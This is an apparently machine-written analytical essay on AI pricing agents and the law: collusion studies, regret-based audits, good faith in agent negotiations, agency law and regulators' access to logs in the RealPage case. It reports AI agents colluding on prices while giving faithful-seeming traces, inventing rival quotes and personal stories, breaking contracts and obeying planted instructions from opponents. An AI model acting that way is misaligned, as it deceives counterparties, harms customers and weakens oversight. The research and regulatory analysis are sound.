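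An agent's reasoning trace can accurately describe what moves its prices even when the agent keeps them well above the competitive level. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, ran nine models in the two-firm market that Fish and colleagues used. They scored from 0 to 1 how well the influences each agent mentioned in its trace, such as the rival's last price, matched the influences that statistical tests found in the market data. GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.94, and still captured 56% of the extra monopoly profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.68 and captured 98%.

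Lee and Park claim in their subtitle that monitoring reasoning traces cannot detect collusion, but their results don't support a claim that strong. Sonnet stated an intention to cooperate in its traces and set prices to match, so anyone who read the traces would have had good reason to investigate. The results do show that accurate reasoning is not evidence of competitive pricing, and that a monitor looking only for discrepancies between words and actions would miss the worst case. A trace that openly favours cooperation would normally be evidence only of tacit collusion, and an authority would still have to find an agreement.

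The high prices also depend on who the rival is. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, started with two identical agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and told to maximise profit over a long horizon. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Agents in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one told to care only about immediate profit | 10% |
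| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older learning algorithm that kept adapting | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model than the other | 21% |

They explain the second row by saying that an impatient agent has more to gain from undercutting and can't credibly threaten to punish anyone later. When agents have unequal data, the less informed one can't reliably tell when the other has cut its price.

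These results are mildly reassuring because real shops differ in many ways, but variety doesn't always help customers. They fared worse with three agents than with two, and differences in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. In Lee's experiment, mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion, and mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets. Gemini also opened with the highest prices, yet earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced just below it. An authority that pursued the shop that gained the most could therefore easily pick one that had followed another shop's prices instead of the one that led.

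So the same instructions may be harmless against one rival and harmful against another. The owner generally can't see whether the rival's agent is patient or how much data it has.

### Testing prices for regret

An authority that can't identify collusion from the agents' instructions or reasoning could try to judge the prices directly. Garra tested one version of this by deducting a penalty from the agents' profits. The penalty grew as the agents kept prices above the competitive level, and he didn't tell them how it worked. With the profit text, the average price fell from $1.73 to $1.51. But he could calculate the competitive price from the demand formula, whereas a real authority would have to estimate it.

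Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that measures a seller's regret, the extra profit the seller could have made by following a better rule while its rivals' prices stayed the same. The audit doesn't need a competitive price for comparison. A competitive seller should have low regret because it takes whatever profit is available, while a seller that holds its price up as part of a collusive arrangement has high regret because it passes up the profit from undercutting.

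The simplest version compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price. Hartline and colleagues use a stricter measure called calibrated regret, in which the better rule can replace each price the seller charged with a different one:

regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ) ]

T is the number of periods, pₜ is the price the seller charged in period t, c is the seller's cost per unit, and xₜ(p) is the number of units it would have sold in period t at price p. The replacement rule σ might be "whenever you charged $40, charge $36 instead".

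Suppose each kettle costs the shop $20, and half of its days are quiet and half are busy. The shop and its rival both charge $40 on quiet days and $50 on busy ones. If the rival's prices stay the same, the shop's daily sales and profits at each price would be:

| Price | Quiet day | Busy day | Average profit if charged every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 | 15 kettles, $240 | 25 kettles, $400 | $320 |
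| $40 | 10 kettles, $200 | 24 kettles, $480 | $340 |
| $46 | 5 kettles, $130 | 23 kettles, $598 | $364 |
| $50 | 3 kettles, $90 | 18 kettles, $540 | $315 |

The shop earns $200 on quiet days and $540 on busy days, an average of $370. No single price would have earned more, so the shop passes the simple test. But if it had charged $36 whenever it charged $40, and $46 whenever it charged $50, it would have averaged $419. The difference of $49 a day is its calibrated regret, so it fails the calibrated regret test. A shop that charged $36 on quiet days and $46 on busy days would pass, so charging more on busy days does not by itself cause a shop to fail.

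For each period, the auditor needs the price, the quantity sold and the probability the algorithm gave each possible price. The probabilities let the auditor estimate sales at prices the shop rarely charged. If the algorithm charges $36 on one in ten quiet days and sells 15 kettles that day, the auditor counts that day as 150 kettles and the other nine as zero, which gives the right average of 15. The auditor also needs a plausible range for the shop's costs.

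This method requires the algorithm to try every price occasionally, but some sellers have innocent reasons not to. For example, a shop may always sell a kettle at $39.99 and never at $40. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement and use pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret consistent with the data. The shop would normally sell no more kettles at $40 than at $39.99, so it can have missed at most a cent of profit per kettle by avoiding $40. But a shop that has only ever charged $40 can't show that $36 would have been less profitable, so it may fail the test.

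The 2025 paper also strengthens the case for the stricter measure. It proves that one seller can lead another that uses certain learning algorithms to charge high prices, which benefits both, even if neither has special knowledge of demand. Both sellers end up with almost no regret against the best single price, so they would pass the simple test.

The test's dependence on the seller's costs is a more serious weakness. If the kettle shop's costs were $32 instead of $20, charging $40 and $50 would be its best choice and its calibrated regret would be zero. A colluding shop can therefore pass by behaving as though its costs were higher than they are. Hartline, Wang and Zhang confirmed this in simulations with Q-learning, an older learning method. The auditor found high regret when given a narrow and accurate range of costs, but low regret when the range extended far above the true cost. They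 suggest that the authority investigate what costs are reasonable in the market, which would require some of the inquiry that a simple test was meant to avoid.

The audit would also change what counts as unlawful. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, two firms at the monopoly price earn $33.75 each. Either could make about $41 in one period by cutting its price to about $1.66 while the other kept its price unchanged. The audit counts that difference as regret, even if the agent was right to expect a price war. Keeping prices high for fear of a price war is the kind of caution that Breyer thought courts couldn't forbid, and current law mostly allows it. But the audit does offer an answer to his question, since it gives each firm a definite rule that it can follow whatever its rivals do: choose the most profitable price given what rivals are charging now.

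Most language-model agents don't report probabilities for their prices, but the shop could estimate those probabilities by re-running each day's decision many times. For algorithms that change slowly, Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest instead treating the prices from a stretch of days as draws from one distribution. Either way, the authority doesn't need to read the shop's instructions, but it can't run the audit from posted prices alone because it also needs to know how many kettles the shop sold.

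## Good faith when an AI agent negotiates

The kettle supplier complains that the shop's agent treated it unfairly, so it doesn't need to show that anyone fixed prices. Whether it can act on this complaint often depends on a duty of good faith.

Good faith is a legal standard of honest and fair conduct toward the other side of a deal. The Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states have adopted for sales of goods, defines it as "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". It takes three main forms:

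- Honesty about facts. The shop breaks this duty if its agent says the warehouse is full of kettles when it is empty.
- A real intention to reach a deal. The shop breaks this duty if it keeps the supplier talking only so that a rival can't buy the stock.
- Fair performance of a contract already made. Suppose the contract lets the shop return kettles it finds unsatisfactory. The shop breaks this duty if it returns good kettles because the market price has fallen.

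The supplier can expose a lie about the warehouse by visiting it. But to prove that the shop never wanted a deal, or returned the kettles unfairly, the supplier has to show what the shop's reasons were.

### Duties before the contract

Article 1112 of the French Civil Code, in force since 2016, allows anyone to start or break off contract negotiations but requires them to act in good faith throughout. A shop that breaks this rule must pay for the supplier's losses, such as wasted legal fees, but not for the profit the supplier hoped to make. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, explicitly treat it as bad faith to start or continue negotiations with no intention of reaching agreement.

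English law mostly rejects a duty to negotiate in good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic processing business promised two would-be buyers that they would stop dealing with anyone else, then sold to another bidder. The House of Lords called such a duty "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". Either side could walk away at any time, for any reason. The buyers kept only £700 in damages for misrepresentation.

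American contract law is closer to the English position. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* applies the duty of good faith to performing and enforcing a contract, but not to negotiating one. The parties can still create that duty themselves. In 2013 Delaware's Supreme Court enforced an express promise to negotiate in good faith, and allowed damages for lost profits where the parties would otherwise have reached a deal. A supplier that distrusts the shop's agent could ask for such a promise before quoting a price.

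Hidden instructions can undermine the good-faith requirement that a buyer be serious much more in Paris than in London, where a supplier generally had no claim against a buyer who wasn't.

### Inferring intent from conduct

Labour law is the main American exception, and labour officials have spent decades inferring negotiators' intentions from their conduct. Under the National Labor Relations Act, employers and unions must meet at reasonable times and "confer in good faith", but neither has to accept a proposal or make a concession. When an employer rejects everything a union proposes, the National Labor Relations Board therefore has to decide whether the employer is bargaining hard, which is lawful, or negotiating without intending to reach an agreement, which is known as surface bargaining.

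The Board considers the employer's conduct as a whole. In *Atlanta Hilton & Tower* (1984), it listed signs of bad faith, including delaying tactics, unreasonable demands, arbitrary scheduling of meetings, withdrawal of terms already agreed, and a negotiator without enough authority. An AI agent could avoid some of these whatever its deployer intended, because it can answer within seconds at any hour and never has to miss a meeting. But unreasonable demands and withdrawn terms are just as visible when they come from an AI agent as when they come from a person.

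The Board can also expect a negotiator to support a claim with evidence. In *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing* (1956), a union asked for a raise of 10 cents an hour. The company offered 2.5 cents, said it couldn't afford more, and refused to show any figures. The Supreme Court held that claims made in good-faith bargaining must be honest, and that the refusal could support a finding of bad faith. If the kettle supplier had the same right, it could ask for proof that $18 was the most the shop could pay.

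Labour negotiations suit this approach because they can last for months and cover many terms. A negotiation over 400 kettles may consist of six emails, which leaves much less conduct to judge.

### Silence and misrepresentation

The shop may keep its $22 ceiling secret almost everywhere. Even French law, which requires parties to disclose some decisive information before a contract, makes an exception for their estimates of what the goods are worth. The difficulty begins when the agent says something untrue:

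| What the agent writes | The truth | Likely treatment in an American commercial dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "We don't discuss our budget" | The ceiling is $22 | Lawful silence |
| "$18 is the most we can pay" | The ceiling is $22 | False, but often treated as ordinary bargaining talk |
| "Our bank has cut our credit" | It hasn't | Misrepresentation |
| "Another supplier has quoted us $16" | Nobody has | Misrepresentation |

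The false claim about $18 is not clearly unlawful. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to others. But under the official comment, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as material facts. The rule doesn't apply to shops, but it reflects a convention that many negotiators know. The supplier's case would be stronger if the agent had given a false reason for the limit.

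### Three hard cases

Suppose the shop has all the kettles it needs but wants to keep the supplier's stock away from a rival until Christmas. It tells its agent to negotiate but never to agree. For three weeks the supplier receives prompt, polite emails with small concessions and new questions about delivery. A cautious buyer might send the same emails, and the instruction that would show the difference is in the agent's log, which the supplier doesn't see.

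The shop has acted in bad faith under French law and the UNIDROIT Principles, and an employer that did this to a union would break American labour law. Under English law and ordinary American contract law, the instruction itself breaks no duty. But if the agent writes that the shop hopes to sign this week, the supplier may have a claim for fraud, because the law treats a person's intention as a fact that can be misrepresented.

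The shop could also achieve the same result with a less incriminating instruction. If each kettle costs the supplier $14 to make and the shop tells its agent to pay no more than $10, there will be no deal, but the log will contain only an ordinary price ceiling. The supplier would have to show that the shop knew the supplier's costs, so even full access to the agent's records might not settle whether the shop negotiated in good faith.

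Suppose nobody has told the agent anything false or asked it to lie. Its instructions are to get a good price, and it tells the supplier that a competitor has quoted $16. The supplier sees a plausible claim that it can't easily check. The log contains no such quote, and re-running the negotiation would show how often the agent invents one.

This is a misrepresentation even though no person thought of it. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), Massachusetts's highest court allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly invented a rival's offer of $10,000 a year in rent. American contract law generally lets a party cancel a contract if the party justifiably relied on a false statement that mattered, even if the statement was made innocently.

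Fraud is harder to establish, because someone must have known that the statement was false or not cared whether it was true. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which concerned contracts made by trading software, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. That software followed fixed rules, but nobody wrote a rule about rival quotes for the shop's agent. Negligence may fit better. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount.

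The choice between these claims depends on evidence that the supplier lacks. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that, without logs or prompts, outsiders mostly can't tell whether a harmful output came from carelessness, recklessness or a deliberate trade-off. If the owner reads the log, finds the invented quote and leaves the agent running unchanged, she will struggle to call the next one innocent. She therefore has a reason not to read the log, unless she is also liable for failing to check.

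Instructions may also change during the negotiation. On Monday the agent truthfully tells the supplier that the shop wants 400 kettles. On Tuesday the owner finds another source for most of them and tells the agent to keep negotiating for the bulk price, although she now needs only 50. The supplier sees no change in the agent's emails. The log shows the change only if it stores every version of the instructions with its date. If it keeps only the latest version, anyone who checks Monday's email against it will think the agent lied that day.

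The owner is free to change her mind, but she may have to correct what her agent said. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor who was selling his practice said it earned £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and most of the income disappeared before the sale. An English court let the buyers cancel because he hadn't told them. By the same reasoning, the shop breaks a duty of honesty if it signs a contract at the bulk price while the supplier still expects to sell 400 kettles. A human buyer would probably remember Monday's statement, but a new run of the agent may not have it in memory, so the shop could break this duty by accident.

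### Private notes and public messages

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) compared what agents wrote for themselves with what they told others. It used prediction markets, in which traders buy and sell shares that pay out if the answer to a question is yes. In each market, three AI agents traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a million. The answer depended on sales in three countries, and in most versions each agent privately knew the result for one country. On every turn, each agent chose a trade and wrote a note that only it would see later. In half the market designs, the agents also posted a public comment. Eight models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, took part in 3,500 markets.

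The private notes averaged 83.5 words and the public comments 40. The difference in length alone doesn't show deceit, since the agents used the notes to justify their trades. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the agent's private information, withheld it or stated the opposite. Telling agents to maximise profit over the whole market, not just the current round, had no detectable effect. Telling them the results of earlier markets, including that comments had not affected accuracy, multiplied the odds of a less truthful or less open comment by about 2.4.

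That figure measures silence and lying on a single scale, which is a problem for judging good faith because traders are often allowed to keep quiet about what they know but not to invent facts. The increase could consist mostly of silence.

The timing of the comments also casts doubt on whether the agents had a plan. The agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even when they knew that the market would last nine rounds. The two agents whose last turns came earlier had nothing to lose by revealing information on those turns, but they hardly revealed more. An outsider could easily mistake a sudden change in openness for strategy.

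Galanis also tested how well agents could infer hidden information from each other's trades. In April 2026 he ran 576 more markets with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one fairly easy version, the final price was within 0.1 of the right answer every time. In the hardest version, which required more steps of reasoning about what other agents knew, the price was that close in 17% of markets. A supplier that uses its own AI agent may still fail to work out what the shop knows.

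### Agents that bargain for people

An agent can also reveal its own deployer's secrets. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as negotiators for ordinary people, for example over a refund or the sale of a bicycle. Each model played 1,435 scenarios against a scripted opponent. The agents revealed the limit of what their principal would accept in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. One agent asked an internet company for a $165 credit but added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145, and the company paid exactly $145.

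At least with these models, hidden limits are therefore easier to detect than the argument about unequal monitoring assumes. None of the models had more than 120 billion parameters, and Liu turned their reasoning off or kept it low, so stronger agents may well reveal less about their limits.

Liu also tested what happens when instructions change. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit on the third turn. Of the deals that agents made after that, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. Overall, 48% of agreements broke at least one duty to the principal, such as confidentiality. Liu's results don't cover whether the agents lied to the other side.

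The opponent in these tests sometimes behaved badly too. False deadlines and invented company rules barely affected the agents, but when the opponent's message contained a planted instruction, such as an order to provide the customer's passport number, models obeyed in 5% to 57% of cases. The supplier owes a duty of good faith just as the shop does, and it would struggle to defend planting such an order as hard bargaining.

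The best evidence from real trades comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each gave an AI agent a $100 budget to buy and sell belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

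People with the weaker agent got worse prices. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

People represented by the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they saw their results side by side, without knowing which model had produced which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. A bad bargain isn't evidence of bad faith, but people who don't notice one are unlikely to ask how it came about, so a regulator that waits for complaints may hear very little.

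One Claude agent also invented facts about its owner. While arranging a day out with an employee's dog, it apologised for a late reply and blamed a recent house move. Anthropic suspects it was playing the part of a person online. The story did no harm, but an agent could invent a rival offer in the same way.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees, and the company re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions. In ordinary trades like these, a counterparty might learn more from the name of the model than from the prompt, but the name wouldn't reveal that the agent had been told never to agree.

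Agents also break contracts they have made. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had pairs of agents negotiate a catering contract, then carry it out over several weeks while prices changed and food spoiled. Agents broke contracts with cooperative partners for extra profit in 16% to 90% of episodes, and easier terms didn't stop them. Telling them not to, or giving them incentives to comply, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though their profits also fell.

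Outsiders can deal with a broken contract more easily than with hidden intentions. A customer can see that a delivery is missing, and usually doesn't have to prove why the supplier broke the contract. Motives matter more where the contract leaves a choice open. The agents didn't add useful terms for unexpected events unless the researchers prompted them, so contracts written by agents may leave many choices open.

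### What a human negotiator adds

People have long sent lawyers and brokers to bargain under secret instructions. A supplier can't tell whether a shop's lawyer has orders to stall, just as it can't tell whether the shop's AI agent does. If people could still negotiate in good faith despite that secrecy, it isn't obvious why AI agents should make good faith weaker.

The supplier is better off in one respect if the shop negotiates through an AI agent instead of a lawyer. A client's instructions to a lawyer are normally privileged, so a court can't demand them unless an exception such as fraud applies. The shop's prompt isn't privileged just because the shop gave it to an AI agent.

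But a human negotiator also has something to lose. A broker who lies to a supplier can be sued personally, even if the client approved the lie. Cheong and colleagues argue that duties work for human agents because of this threat and the risk to their income and reputation, and that AI agents have nothing comparable at stake. The shop has a reputation, and a model could acquire one too. If a model became known for inventing quotes, suppliers might refuse to deal with it. However, that would mainly hurt the developer and honest shops that use the model, while the shop that wrote a dishonest prompt could switch to another model.

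Professional duties also limit what a client can get done. Lawyers are not allowed to help with fraud, and they can lose their licence if they do. A developer could train a model to follow a similar rule, which would then apply in every shop that used the model. Later models in the tests by Jiang and colleagues pushed a business's preferred option less often, which suggests that developers can change this kind of behaviour. Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic, because people can bypass safety training with fairly few resources and someone has to anticipate each situation in which a model should refuse. A human buyer can recognise a new kind of dishonesty and decline to take part.

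A human buyer who refuses also knows what the shop wanted, and she may leave and tell someone or testify later, which an AI agent can't do. The log can partly make up for this because it preserves exact words, which people forget. But the shop controls the log, whereas a former employee may come forward without the shop's permission.

An AI agent could therefore have rules of conduct and leave a more exact record than a person's memory. But it can't replace the second person whose cooperation the owner used to need. To deceive a supplier through a human buyer, the owner had to persuade someone who might refuse or later tell others, while with an AI agent she may only have to edit a sentence in its instructions.

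### What agency law gives the other side

Agency law protects the people who deal with an agent mainly by giving the agent a reason to say whom it represents. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe three situations, which lead to different results when the agent is software:

| What the supplier knows | Who is bound if the agent is a person | Who is left if the agent is software |
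|---|---|---|
| The agent acts for the shop (disclosed principal) | The shop | The shop |
| The agent acts for someone, but not for whom (unidentified principal) | The agent and the shop | The shop, once the supplier finds out who it is |
| Nothing about a principal (undisclosed principal) | The agent and the shop | The shop, if the supplier ever discovers it |

A human agent who hides the principal's identity may have to perform the contract personally. Software doesn't face that risk, and some principals have reasons to stay hidden. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues list wanting to hide one's identity among the reasons people use intermediaries. Riedl and Desai (2025) call this the disclosure problem in *AI Agents and the Law* and propose that developers train agents to identify their principals.

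Desai and Riedl are optimistic about a technical solution. Sellers control the interface for most online purchases, so they can require the buyer's identity and proof of authority before accepting an order. Desai and Riedl argue that this requirement can be more reliable than a human agent's fear of liability. It should work well for a standard purchase on a website, but it helps less when two agents bargain by email, unless the supplier insists on the same checks there.

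The supplier also needs to know that the agent's promises bind the shop. Suppose the owner lowers the ceiling to $17 and the agent, still following its old instructions, accepts $21. The shop is probably bound. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal must honour a deal if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. Software isn't legally an agent, so this doctrine applies at most by analogy. But the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, supports the same result by providing that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Without rules like these, as Desai and Riedl explain, principals could keep the profitable deals and disown the rest.

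Apparent authority doesn't help the supplier if a stranger sets up an agent that falsely claims to buy for the shop, because the shop did nothing to suggest that the agent was acting for it. Agency law has another remedy, the implied warranty of authority, under which a person who claims to contract for someone else in effect promises that they have the power to do so. If they don't have it, they owe the other side its losses, including the profit it expected from the deal. An AI agent can't pay, so the supplier has to find whoever deployed it. A platform that verified deployers or guaranteed their agents' authority could solve this problem.

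None of these rules entitles the supplier to know the agent's limits or the shop's intentions. They help mainly after the agent has claimed to make a deal. If the shop told its agent never to agree, there is no contract to enforce, so the agent's authority makes no difference.

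## How regulators and courts obtain the records

If the kitchenware shop told its agent never to agree to a deal, the log may still contain that instruction, and a court or prosecutor could order the shop to hand it over. Glad based the best reply to the whole argument on this fact in his May 2026 speech to antitrust lawyers. When price fixing moves into software, he said, "the paper trail does not disappear. It multiplies." Bidding software stores each bid as data, pricing assistants log users' questions, and changes to the settings are dated. Two owners who agree on $40 over lunch may leave no evidence, but if each then types the figure into her agent's instructions, they create two dated files.

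If Glad is right, it matters much less that outsiders normally see only prices and messages, because an investigator with legal powers can see most of what the deployer sees. But the records help only if the shop has kept them, someone is suspicious enough to ask for them, and the investigator can make sense of them.

Glad's main example is public procurement. His division has trained more than 47,000 federal agents and compliance professionals to spot signs of bid rigging, and this work has led to more than 85 convictions. However, public buyers have unusually good access to evidence for a victim, because they receive every bid and must keep records. By contrast, a competition authority looking into kettle prices starts with only the prices.

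### People who might report it

Glad also expects more witnesses when competitors share a pricing tool. A few executives might know about a traditional cartel, and they have strong reasons to keep quiet. With a shared tool, the engineers who built it, the data scientists who chose its training data, the managers who approved it and the people who sold it also know about it, and any of them might call the Justice Department.

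Under the Justice Department's leniency program, which dates from 1993, the first company to report a cartel and cooperate can avoid a criminal conviction, and so can its cooperating employees. In January 2026 the Department also paid its first reward to an antitrust whistleblower, $1 million for information that led to charges of bid rigging in online used-car auctions. Glad describes the result as two races to report, one between companies and another between each company and its own staff. While a company spends weeks deciding whether to confess, an employee may report it first.

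A little arithmetic shows why the number of insiders matters. Suppose each person who knows about a scheme has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people reports it is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

With five executives, that comes to about 10%. With 40 engineers, managers and salespeople, it comes to about 55%.

But Glad's list of witnesses applies to a company that builds pricing software and sells it to competitors. A kettle shop that rents a general-purpose model doesn't need engineers. If two shop owners agree on a price and each edits her own agent's instructions, only two people know, and the same formula gives about 4%. The developer's staff might be able to find the instructions on their servers, but they would have no reason to look. So AI may add witnesses when firms build pricing tools together, but reduce their number when one person can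 set up an agent alone.

Leniency also depends on someone knowing there is a crime to confess. If the two agents arrived at $40 without an agreement between the owners, neither owner has anything to report.

The used-car case supports Glad's view of insiders better than his view of records. The auctions took place online and presumably left plenty of data, yet he says detecting the scheme required an insider.

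### What survives until someone asks

American law has no general rule that a shop must keep its pricing agent's logs. A duty to preserve evidence normally begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. If a party then loses electronic records it should have kept, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the court repair the harm to the other side. The court can also tell a jury to assume the records were unfavourable, but only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A shop that automatically deletes its logs after 30 days, long before anyone complains, has probably done nothing wrong.

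Deleting logs early is a serious problem for anyone who has to infer dishonesty from behaviour. The kettle supplier needed about 150 deals to tell an agent instructed to bluff from one that makes honest mistakes. At one deal a week, that takes almost three years. By then, a shop that deletes its logs after 30 days would have records of only the last four or five deals.

Many shops will keep their logs for longer because they need them to fix errors and settle disputes. Justice Department guidance gives them another reason. Since November 2024, its criteria for judging a company's compliance program have included questions about AI and pricing software, such as whether compliance staff are involved when the company introduces a new tool. A company that can't explain how its agent sets prices will do badly on those questions. As Glad puts it, "'The model did it' is not compliance." The guidance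 also gives owners a reason to read logs they might be tempted to avoid, but only if they think a prosecutor might one day be interested in their company.

The Department of Justice can demand documents before it has proof of a violation. Under the Antitrust Civil Process Act, it can demand them from anyone it has reason to believe holds material relevant to a civil antitrust investigation, without first filing a lawsuit. In a criminal investigation, a grand jury can issue subpoenas. These powers are much stronger than a private plaintiff's. But an antitrust authority has limited staff, and they have to pick this kettle market out of thousands of others in which two shops charge the same price.

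### The RealPage judgment

The most detailed example of a government gaining access to a pricing system is the US case against RealPage, the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. The Department of Justice and several states sued in August 2024. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the Department alleges that landlords gave RealPage private data on new leases, renewals and occupancy, and that two of RealPage's products used that data to recommend rents to competing landlords.

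Some of the evidence of purpose came from people's own words, so the government didn't have to work out the purpose from the code. According to the complaint, RealPage and the landlords knew that the software was designed to align prices, and explained it with a saying about a rising tide and ships.

RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement restricts the data that goes into the software and mostly doesn't address why anyone charged a particular rent. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may not use competing landlords' private data when the software is running. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a current lease.

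A breach of these rules would be invisible to someone who saw only the rents, so the settlement also provides for inspection. Under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), a court-appointed monitor can:

- obtain or inspect the software's code and pseudocode, meaning a plain-language description of the steps a program takes
- obtain documents that show how RealPage trains its models and how the software arrives at a price
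- obtain documents that show whether it uses or shares private data
- interview officers, employees and agents, whom RealPage may not punish for talking

RealPage pays for the monitor and any experts the monitor hires, and it violates the judgment if it doesn't pay promptly. The terms still give the company little influence over the monitor. The Department chooses the monitor, subject to the court's approval, and approves the terms of the contract. RealPage can suggest three candidates, whom the Department may ignore, and can object to the monitor's actions only for malfeasance.

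The monitor's access to people and records is subject to "reasonable protection for trade secrets" and to legal privilege. The trade-secret wording suggests safeguards on how the monitor handles secrets, not a general right to withhold them. But the company can still argue over that wording, and companies often most want to protect the parts of a pricing system that investigators most want to see.

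The monitor serves for three years after the work plan becomes final, and the Department can extend the term by up to 18 months. The first report is due six months after the Department approves the plan, and later reports are due yearly, so a three-year term would probably produce three reports. The Department itself can also inspect the code and question employees.

The settlement is now in force. On 18 May 2026, MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's decision, though its summary called the approval preliminary. The next day, Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) reported that the judge had approved the deal. In a July filing, the Department of Justice (2026) described the judgment as "entered".

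### Who gains sight of the system

Tenants don't get to see what the monitor finds. The judgment forbids the Department and the monitor to share the reports, or anything else they obtain under it, with anyone outside the federal executive branch. It makes exceptions for court proceedings in which the United States is a party and for disclosures that the law requires. If someone subpoenas the monitor, the monitor must notify RealPage before disclosing anything, so that the company can try to block the disclosure. A tenant could file a freedom of information request, but the rules on confidential business information would apply.

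| | Code and training documents | Monitor's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Yes | Writes them |
| Justice Department | Yes | Yes |
| States with their own cases | Only what they obtain in those cases | Not normally |
| Tenants | No | Not normally |

Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements that pay renters in a separate class action against RealPage and many large landlords. Renters began filing those lawsuits in late 2022, so the case took almost four years. Their lawyers could demand documents during that time, but renters don't learn from a settlement how the software set their rent.

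Even the states have to obtain their own evidence. The Charlotte television station WSOC-TV confirmed with North Carolina's attorney general that the state's case continues. RealPage has argued that the federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over. A group of states has asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *NJ Judge Orders RealPage Parties To Renew Discovery Talks* reports that the judge in New Jersey's lawsuit against RealPage and a dozen landlords postponed the first scheduling conference and told the two sides to make a real effort to narrow their differences.

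Secrecy has some justification. If the Department published RealPage's code, rivals could copy it, and landlords might learn enough about each other's strategies to coordinate more easily. But secrecy also means tenants have to trust the Department to read the reports carefully and act on them.

### Applying the same powers to an AI agent

A proposed settlement from July 2026 covers Willow Bridge, a deployer that manages more than 240,000 apartments and used software supplied by RealPage. Willow Bridge also has its own pricing software. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that the Department could inspect that in-house software's code and pseudocode, along with documents on how it is trained, how it sets prices and how those processes change. If Willow Bridge rents a product from another company, it would have to give the Department 30 days' notice and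 either obtain a certificate from the supplier that the product follows the rules on competitors' data or accept a monitor.

Most firms with AI agents rent the model, so the certificate is probably the closer precedent for the kettle shop. A developer could certify that its model doesn't pass one shop's private data to another, but it couldn't honestly certify what instructions the shop will later give the agent. The proposed settlement also requires annual audits by the company's own compliance officer, which might catch an improper instruction if the shop had kept every version of its instructions.

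Suppose a monitor with the powers in the RealPage judgment inspected the kettle shop. The shop's code might be a few hundred lines that collect stock figures, send a prompt to the developer's model and post the answer on the website. The pseudocode would read "ask the model for a price". The documents that show how the model was trained belong to the developer, which isn't a party to the case. The prompt and the logs would be much more useful than the code or pseudocode, and the monitor could see them under its general right to inspect books and records.

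Even then, the monitor might not be able to interpret them, since Fish and colleagues had to run their agents to learn which instructions led to the highest prices. The RealPage judgment doesn't expressly give the monitor a right to run the software with changed inputs. It does let the monitor take whatever steps the monitor and the Department consider necessary, which might be enough. A judgment written for AI agents should state this right explicitly and require the company to keep the same version of the model available wherever the company controls that.

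### Asking for prompts in a lawsuit

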